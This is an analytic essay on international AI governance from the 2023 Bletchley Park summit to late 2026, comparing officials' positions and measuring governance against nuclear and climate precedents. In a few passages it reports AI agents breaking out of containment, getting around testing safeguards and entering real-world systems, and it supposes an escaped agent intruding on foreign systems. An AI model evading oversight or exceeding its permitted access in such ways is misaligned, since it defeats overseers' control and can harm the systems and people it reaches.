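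Both of her examples of threats to humanity were cases of misuse. The speech did not mention AI systems escaping human control, the danger Sunak had raised the week before. She went further than he did on law, calling on Congress to legislate "swiftly". She said the companies' voluntary commitments were only a first step because, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies had put profit before people's safety. She also announced that 30 countries had joined an American commitment on the responsible use of military AI, a subject the Bletchley Declaration does not mention.

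Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, also compared AI with the nuclear age in her speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023* (Raimondo, 2023). She said that superpowers in the nuclear age had come together to create "global mechanisms of assurance", even while they competed. She called AI "an even more complex problem" because it involved every nation and the private sector as well. She wanted "the commitment of every country" to prevent misuse and keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands.

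That treats frontier AI as a weakest-link problem, in which one careless country can undo the efforts of the rest. Raimondo's own announcements were much more modest. They included an American AI safety institute, a partnership with the British one, and a request that developers disclose their safety measures. She offered other countries cooperation on standards and research but said nothing about limits on American companies. Nuclear assurance, by contrast, depended on inspectors and on limits that applied to the superpowers as well.

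### Von der Leyen and Guterres

Von der Leyen drew lessons from aviation's habit of reporting every error publicly and following it up, and from the rapid sharing of alerts in cybersecurity. Her lesson from the atomic bomb was that scientists must be independent and free to call out risks. This is a strange lesson, unless she meant it as a warning, because the Manhattan Project's scientists worked in secret for the army. She didn't mention inspectors, which people who make the nuclear comparison usually have in mind.

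Von der Leyen was probably the clearest about law of the leaders at the summit. She wanted "binding principled rules" and public authorities with powers to intervene, because those authorities are ultimately responsible for citizens' safety. She said complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested", so developers also had to act quickly when problems occurred. She thought developers should bear more responsibility for more capable and riskier models. She admitted that she did not know how close anyone was to machines that can reason, and her argument did not depend on a forecast of catastrophe. Her case was in one respect easier to make than Sunak's, because the EU's AI Act was already near the end of the legislative process.

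Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's Statement at the UK AI Safety Summit*, argued that AI's risks need new solutions but not new principles, because the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already provide them. He listed the possibility "that people could lose control" of AI among today's threats, whereas Teo's group had treated it as a future risk. His longer-term worries included jobs, new weapons, the combination of AI with biotechnology, and the production of most advanced chips in one of the world's most geopolitically sensitive places, presumably Taiwan.

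UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke most strongly about inequality. "This is not a risk; it's a reality," he said, citing a report in which no African country was among the 50 best prepared for AI. In July he had welcomed the idea of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but at Bletchley Park he left the choice of institution to a new UN advisory body, whose first task was to study which ways of governing technology had worked before.

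### Ministers who disagreed about timing

Bruno Le Maire, then France's finance minister, thought innovation had to come before regulation. He wanted conditions in which a "European OpenAI" could grow, and worried about a few private companies in a few countries controlling the technology. He was agnostic about catastrophe, telling reporters that "nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be," according to Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*. He saw this uncertainty as a reason for states, including China, to work with companies on regulation.

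France signed the Declaration but kept resisting the British and American emphasis on frontier risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Later that November, France, Germany and Italy reportedly proposed that developers of large general-purpose models should regulate themselves under the EU's AI Act, while Spain wanted stricter rules. Von der Leyen's demand for binding rules therefore did not determine what European governments would accept.

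India's minister of state for electronics and IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, took the opposite view from Le Maire's. He said governments had let innovation get ahead of regulation with social media, which led to "toxicity, misinformation and the weaponisation" of the internet, and he did not want to repeat this with AI. ANI's *India looks at AI with prism of openness, safety, trust and accountability* (2023) also reports his view that a coalition of nations should shape the rules, rather than one or two countries. Back in Delhi, he expected governments to reach a global framework at the next summit, in South Korea in 2024, according to IANS's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework* (2023).

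Chandrasekhar's argument is about premise 2 and does not depend on premise 1. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible can still believe that governments regulated social media too late. The same is true of the argument made by van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, whom the first day's discussions had convinced that "we need to regulate as fast as we can". She told Computer Weekly that companies wanted time to test their models before any rules came in, but also wanted to release products because, they said, only ordinary users could test them properly. "This doesn't give me a lot of comfort," she said. She wanted more voluntary commitments soon, so long as they were not "the endgame".

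Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, wanted every country to have a say. He offered to contribute to an international mechanism for governing AI, and his delegation asked for more representation of developing countries (Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*). He also described a "people-centred approach" and called for AI technology that helps to prevent risks (RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit*, 2023).

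Wu also called for making AI technologies available to the public "on open source terms", report Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters. That would help countries without a frontier AI industry, but it would also spread models that nobody could take back, which Yi Zeng's group was warning about at the same event. The two positions are compatible if developers open up ordinary models and keep the most dangerous ones closed, though it is hard to decide which models belong in each group.

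### Which premises the officials accepted

The urgency claim has four premises: a catastrophe is possible and likely enough to matter, waiting for proof would be too harmful, states must act together, and joint action would do more good than harm. The table sorts the Declaration and the officials' remarks by these premises. Every government represented had accepted the Declaration, so "left aside" means only that the official added nothing to the Declaration on that premise.

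| | 1. Catastrophe | 2. Cost of waiting | 3. Acting together | 4. Good outweighs harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Possible; likelihood left aside | Accepted for research | Accepted in a mild form | Accepted, if rules are "proportionate" |
| Sunak | Accepted, but called loss of control unlikely | Accepted for testing, doubted for laws | Accepted | Accepted |
| Donelan | Possible, but contentious | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
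| King Charles | Left aside | Accepted | Accepted | Left aside |
| Harris | Accepted for misuse | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, if present harms count too |
| Raimondo | Implied by the nuclear comparison | Left aside | Accepted for every country | Accepted |
| Von der Leyen | Left aside | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Guterres | Dangers named; likelihood left aside | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted, if all countries benefit |
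| Wu | Left aside | Left aside | Accepted | Accepted, if countries have equal rights |
| Le Maire | Doubted that anyone knows | Doubted | Accepted | Accepted, if rules favour innovation |
| Chandrasekhar | Left aside | Accepted | Accepted | Left aside |
| Van Huffelen | Left aside | Accepted | Left aside | Left aside |

Nearly everyone accepted premise 3, but hardly anyone took a position on premise 1, even though the main reason for states to act together is that the danger is serious. This made diplomatic sense because, for most of these officials, acting together meant research, shared standards and more meetings, which demand little of a government even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. None of the officials used their speeches to propose joint limits on frontier AI, which would demand much more.

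The King used climate change to call for unity, Raimondo used the nuclear age to show that rivals can cooperate, and von der Leyen used the atomic bomb to argue for independent science. None of them asked for money, inspectors or treaties on the scale of those precedents.

### Three camps, according to an Oxford professor

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who now teaches at Oxford, attended the first day and noticed "a very polite but fundamental disagreement". In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he sorts the participants into three camps. Doomers, as their critics call them, fear that people are about to create something cleverer than themselves, which could lead to human extinction. Optimists, of whom Meta is the loudest, see mostly benefits. Securo-pragmatists, including Martin, see separate problems,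 from disinformation to bioweapons, and think people can manage them if they prepare.

The securo-pragmatists see AI safety as a set of separate problems that each need their own remedy. In their view, protecting workers from automation has almost nothing in common with keeping humans in charge of military systems. Martin accepts that somebody should monitor existential risk, and thinks even the wildest optimist would agree, but he is concerned about how governments divide their limited effort.

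His evidence is the history of cybersecurity. A decade or two earlier, governments had warned in good faith of a "cyber 9/11", and he thinks this distracted them from the basic software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He knows that history first-hand, and it is a better example of distraction than most critics of the summit have offered. But one false alarm is weak evidence that the next will be false too. Governments had also feared a pandemic for years before Covid-19, and hardly anyone now thinks they prepared too much. Fixing the software flaws would also not have prevented every form of cyber 9/11, so governments might have needed to work on both problems.

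Martin's camps fit the ministers only roughly. Harris sounded like a securo-pragmatist, and Martin thought she had balanced the distant and practical risks "a little more deftly" than Sunak. Le Maire leaned towards the optimists. No minister spoke like a doomer, though Teo's summary allowed for doomers' fears. Van Huffelen fits none of the camps, because Martin sorts people by how dangerous they think AI is, and Van Huffelen's demand for quick regulation did not depend on that.

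Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who had called for a pause, was more optimistic than Martin. According to DIGITIMES, he told reporters that the argument between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms was "starting to melt away". He said those who feared loss of control had realised they needed the other side as allies to get any safety standards at all. He and Martin could both be right, since people can support the same standard for different reasons. The alliance would be harder to maintain when a government had to choose which side's priorities to fund.

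### The testing agreement

On the second day, a smaller group made a separate agreement to test new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU. It also lists Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Eighteen countries that had accepted the Declaration are not listed, including India, Brazil and all three African signatories.

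China was not on it either, and Reuters reports that the hosts did not include Chinese representatives in the second day's talks. Sunak called the participants "like-minded governments". There was a practical case for leaving China out, because the tests were to cover national security, and a rival could learn from detailed results how to misuse a model or where its safeguards were weak.

Under the agreement, each government would ensure that outside experts tested frontier models developed in its country, before and after release. Governments would work towards common testing methods. They would also share results with countries where companies planned to offer a model, if this could be done "safely, securely and appropriately". Companies remained responsible for fixing any problems the tests found. The British AI safety institute's first job was to have its tests ready for the models due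 in 2024.

This was a real change, since until then the companies had been almost the only ones testing their models. But Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* describes the deal as legally non-binding, and its terms do not cover what happens when a model fails. A company could let a government test its model, learn that it helped people make a pathogen, and release it anyway without breaking any specific promise. Participants had put off some ideas to later summits, including the "gates" that would have prevented this.

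China's absence from the testing agreement mattered less than its absence from an agreement on limits would. Most of the leading developers in 2023 were American and had joined, so the agreement covered nearly all frontier AI, and a country can test its own models whether or not its rivals do the same. But with China absent, the two countries lost a chance to start developing common testing methods. If they ever agree to limit frontier AI, each will have to trust tests of the other's models. Wu had called for a testing and assessment system in his speech the day before.

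## How far governments have since acted as the comparison would require

On 16 September 2026, UN Secretary-General Guterres named "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was using "existential" about as loosely as Harris had, since inequality does not threaten human extinction. But he put AI level with climate change, which the 2023 Bletchley Declaration had not done. Later that month, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly, up from three in 2017, as Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports.

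Speeches cost little, so it is more useful to ask whether governments have done for AI what they did about nuclear weapons and the climate. Nuclear and climate practice suggest five tests:

1. Binding duties: would a state or company that ignored the rules be breaking the law?
2. Verification: can outsiders check whether it keeps them?
3. Permanent institutions: does anybody work on the problem between summits, with their own staff and money?
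4. Main powers: do the states that could cause the danger take part?
5. Deadlines: has anyone agreed to do something by a certain date?

The tests measure effort and not success. Climate diplomacy passes most of them, and emissions rose anyway.

| | Nuclear weapons | Climate change | Frontier AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties | Most states must never acquire the bomb | States must set targets and report, but need not meet the targets | EU and some national laws; no treaty limits |
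| Verification | IAEA inspectors, though not for American or Russian arsenals | Common reporting rules and expert reviews | Voluntary tests and audits; no state can check another |
| Permanent institutions | The IAEA, with about 2,500 staff and over €400 million a year | A UN secretariat, the IPCC and several funds | A UN scientific panel, a yearly UN dialogue and national testing institutes |
| Main powers | The five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty; four others with the bomb do not | Nearly every state, but the United States has left the Paris Agreement | The United States and China talk to each other; the United States rejects global governance |
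| Deadlines | New treaty members have 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force | A new target every five years | Mostly requests and voluntary promises |

### Binding duties

The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act took effect in August 2024, and developers of the largest general-purpose models must now test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. American and Chinese companies must comply to sell in Europe. But the Act excludes military AI and does little about models that a developer runs only internally, as OpenAI was doing with its agents when they broke out.

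There is also a binding treaty on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The treaty aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States need not apply it to national security, and it sets no limits on frontier AI.

Otherwise governments have relied on promises from companies. At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. As written, this is stricter than anything governments have agreed among themselves since. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

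President Trump took a similar approach on 29 September 2026, when he and the leaders of the main American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed, as did OpenAI's president, Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company will set up "robust internal controls", work with an outside auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee evaluate the auditor's reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the accord also includes protections against AI getting into systems by accident.

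According to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". He suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

The accord could still do some good. Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, neither of whom is known for welcoming oversight, have now endorsed outside audits. Companies already hire the auditors who check their accounts, and this works fairly well because the law sets accounting standards and punishes executives who falsify the books. But the AI accord is voluntary, so a company could choose easy standards or ignore a bad report without breaking any law.

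The international calls of autumn 2026 are not binding either. On 9 November, at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron, governments and companies issued the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). The Next Web reported that the promise of outside testing applies only "where appropriate", a qualifier that governments had also used often at Bletchley Park.

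In September, Norway and Finland launched a stricter call, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders who signed it ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing" of frontier models, although only governments can make testing mandatory and most of the signatories lead governments.

### Verification

In September, Guterres warned that "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied" voluntary pauses will not solve the problem. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was of this kind, since outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of it.

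No state can inspect another's AI development today. The leaders who signed the Norwegian and Finnish call asked UN members only to "explore" creating an international institution to change that. It would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. Of everything governments have endorsed since 2023, this proposal comes closest to an IAEA for AI and to the agreements that tighten when a dangerous ability appears. Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 21 September, and the number of countries had risen to 32 by 20 November.

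The United States and China made a more limited agreement during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. They set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a communication channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House did not define what counts as an incident, but in earlier talks the Americans had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security.

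The headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the channel to the nuclear hotline. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. So a hotline can be a first step towards a firmer agreement. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese systems, a hotline could also keep Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for a deliberate attack. But it would not help either side find a secret training run, because each hears only what the other chooses to tell it.

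The two governments also published different versions of their deal. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese State Council's version, quoted by ChinaTechNews, uses "AI" throughout. The difference hardly matters for a dialogue, but an agreement on inspections would require both sides to accept one definition of, say, a training run.

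AI safety institutes have done the best groundwork for verification. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network of these institutes to develop common tests, but China is not a member. In 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the Trump administration turned the American one into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both dropped "safety" from their names but still test models. Their staff depend on companies for access and have no right to examine a developer in another member's territory.

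### Permanent institutions with money

The summits that began at Bletchley Park have no secretariat or budget, so each host chooses its own summit's focus. Britain held the AI Safety Summit, France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The hosts' main announcements also shifted to investment. In Paris, Macron presented €109 billion of planned private investment in AI in France, and von der Leyen presented a plan to raise €200 billion across the EU. In New Delhi, the Indian government reported more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

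The AI summits have turned from safety towards promoting investment, rather as if the yearly climate conference had begun promoting power stations. Investment in AI is not necessarily bad for safety, and countries without data centres have good reason to want some. But a permanent secretariat might have kept unfinished business from the Bletchley Park summit on the agenda, including the idea that a model should pass through "gates" before release.

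The UN's arrangements are more durable. Besides its scientific panel, the UN now has the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to every member state. It first met in Geneva in July 2026 and is due to meet in New York in 2027. The first session lasted about two days, and its chairs wrote a summary instead of asking governments to negotiate decisions. According to Xinhua, Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that governments should use the dialogue to agree on common baselines for frontier AI.

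Annual meetings can eventually produce a treaty, as the climate convention's conferences did with the Paris Agreement. They can also fail, as in November 2026, when governments left the conference in Antalya, Türkiye, without an overall agreement. Guterres complained that they had "failed to rise to the level of ambition this crisis demands" (allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026)).

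Guterres was speaking in Barbados, where he and the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown the next day, 23 November. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and campaign groups took part, according to Xinhua. They discussed Guterres's proposal for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, had said beforehand that "it's not a treaty, it's not regulation". Countries would use the framework to build their own ability to deal with AI risks.

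That aim is modest, and it is hard to see what independent overseers could do to a government or company that ignored them, but the need is real. Gill said that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have only six. A government that cannot test a foreign model, or detect one attacking its hospitals, can contribute little to a wider agreement. Mottley argued that a country unable to understand and regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people.

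The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urges governments, businesses and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips (Xinhua). These proposals would mainly widen access to AI. Guterres set a target of $3 billion for his proposed Global Fund, little more than 1% of what companies and investors pledged in New Delhi. Nobody has proposed a budget for international inspections, because there is no agreement for inspectors to enforce.

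### Participation of the United States and China

An agreement to limit frontier AI would do little without the two countries that have most of the computing power, and their record at the summits is uneven.

| Declaration | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
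| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The New Delhi declaration had the widest support, but it was mostly about spreading AI's benefits and contained little on catastrophe. China did not join the Seoul statement, which was the most specific about severe risks.

The American and British governments gave different reasons for refusing to sign the Paris declaration. The American government wanted less attention to the dangers of AI. J. D. Vance, the vice-president, told the summit that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. The British government said it wanted more attention to some of the dangers, complaining that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with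 national security. Britain may also have wanted to avoid annoying the new American administration.

The United States has since fairly consistently opposed global governance of AI. In September 2025, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. After the deal with China a year later, he wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected "a globalist scheme of control". Stan adds that Washington has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. At a meeting of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, but said it had harmful elements that people must manage carefully (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety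 Coordination* (2026)).

Xi takes the opposite position in public. In Shanghai in July, he called for shared rules and technical standards. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump said afterwards that he and Xi agreed that guardrails were good. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

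The two countries made their most concrete promise earlier, in November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement includes no means of checking compliance, but it is clear and covers a plausible route to disaster. Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that putting AI into nuclear command systems was "a recipe for catastrophe".

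Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders left Shenzhen without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) adds that analysts saw new American curbs on AI chips as a test of the détente. An agreement to count chips would require the two governments to cooperate on goods that the United States is trying to keep from China.

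Other states have begun to act without the United States and China. Neither country was among the first signatories of the Norwegian and Finnish call or of the Paris Call, which 17 states and ten AI developers had endorsed by 20 November. The hosts at Bridgetown expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend.

These groups have more influence than their computing power suggests. The Dutch prime minister signed the Norwegian and Finnish call, and his government controls exports of ASML's chipmaking machines. The European Commission also signed, and developers effectively need its approval to reach about 450 million customers. But so far the signatories have not threatened to use either advantage.

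### Deadlines

At Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later. They suggested that the thresholds might cover abilities such as helping someone acquire biological or chemical weapons, or evading human oversight. This was the right kind of task, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and no institution was responsible for asking why. The companies did better, and most kept their promise to publish their safety policies by the same summit.

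Guterres has asked governments to develop his framework by November 2027. No government promised to meet that date, because the organisers of the Bridgetown summit had planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026 (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026), so his successor will have to decide whether to press for it. A year is enough time for a non-binding framework, since diplomats prepared the Bletchley Declaration in ten weeks. Agreeing binding limits in a year would be exceptionally fast, as even the Montreal Protocol took longer.

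States also miss binding deadlines. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and had 18 months to bring an inspection agreement into force, but took more than six years. The delay was a breach that other members could cite, and in hindsight it was a warning. The United States and China, by contrast, would not breach any binding commitment if they let their dialogue lapse.

### What explains the gap

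By these tests, governments have not treated AI as urgently as the comparison would require. They may doubt the danger, or believe in it but fear falling behind a rival. Or they may need more time, because international agreements are slow and this effort is three years old.

A government that doubted the danger would skip even the measures that wouldn't set it back in a race, such as requiring outside tests of its own companies' models for dangerous abilities. The United States government has left these tests voluntary, although American companies lead the field and could probably do them without falling behind. This is decent evidence that it doubts the danger. Its hostility to global governance is weaker evidence, because the Trump administration seems to dislike most international bodies, whatever their purpose. It has also left the World Health Organization, though it can hardly doubt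 after Covid-19 that pandemics happen.

Guterres blames rivalry, and on 24 November described "an uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitics. There is clearly a race, but leaders who thought limits necessary and failed to adopt them only because they distrusted each other would offer to stop if the other side stopped too and let inspectors in. The United States made roughly this kind of offer about atomic energy in 1946. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly made one about AI. Both are behaving like states in the two-state game that expect little harm from racing, and rivalry alone is enough to keep such states racing.

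Governments have generally been keenest to control AI where they would lose least by it. China's warnings about human control may be sincere, but it gives up little by making them, since a limit on the most advanced models would suit the country in second place. Most countries that signed the Norwegian and Finnish call also gave up little, because hardly any of them has a leading developer to restrain.

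The argument that AI governance is still young has some merit. In May 1948, less than three years after Hiroshima, the UN commission charged with bringing atomic energy under international control reported that it had reached an impasse. AI governance is much further along at the same age, with a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue, a network of testing institutes and a promised hotline.

But a young process should get stronger as it grows, and this one weakened between 2024 and early 2026. Governments dropped the thresholds they had promised at Seoul, two of them refused to sign the summit statement in Paris, and the summits turned to investment. The process recovered only in the autumn of 2026, because, according to the Norwegian and Finnish call, AI systems had been getting around testing safeguards and into real-world systems. Governments seem to have responded to incidents after years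 of paying much less attention to forecasts. This suggests that many of them did doubt the danger and that evidence can change their minds. It is less reassuring about dangers that aren't preceded by smaller incidents.

Inaction is also a poor guide to what governments believe, as the nuclear case shows. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed in Shenzhen that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). None of the three doubts that nuclear weapons can destroy his country, yet on that day they put about as much new effort into reducing nuclear risk as Trump and Xi put into AI risk. The nuclear column of the table looks much stronger mainly because earlier governments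 had already negotiated the treaty and trained the inspectors.
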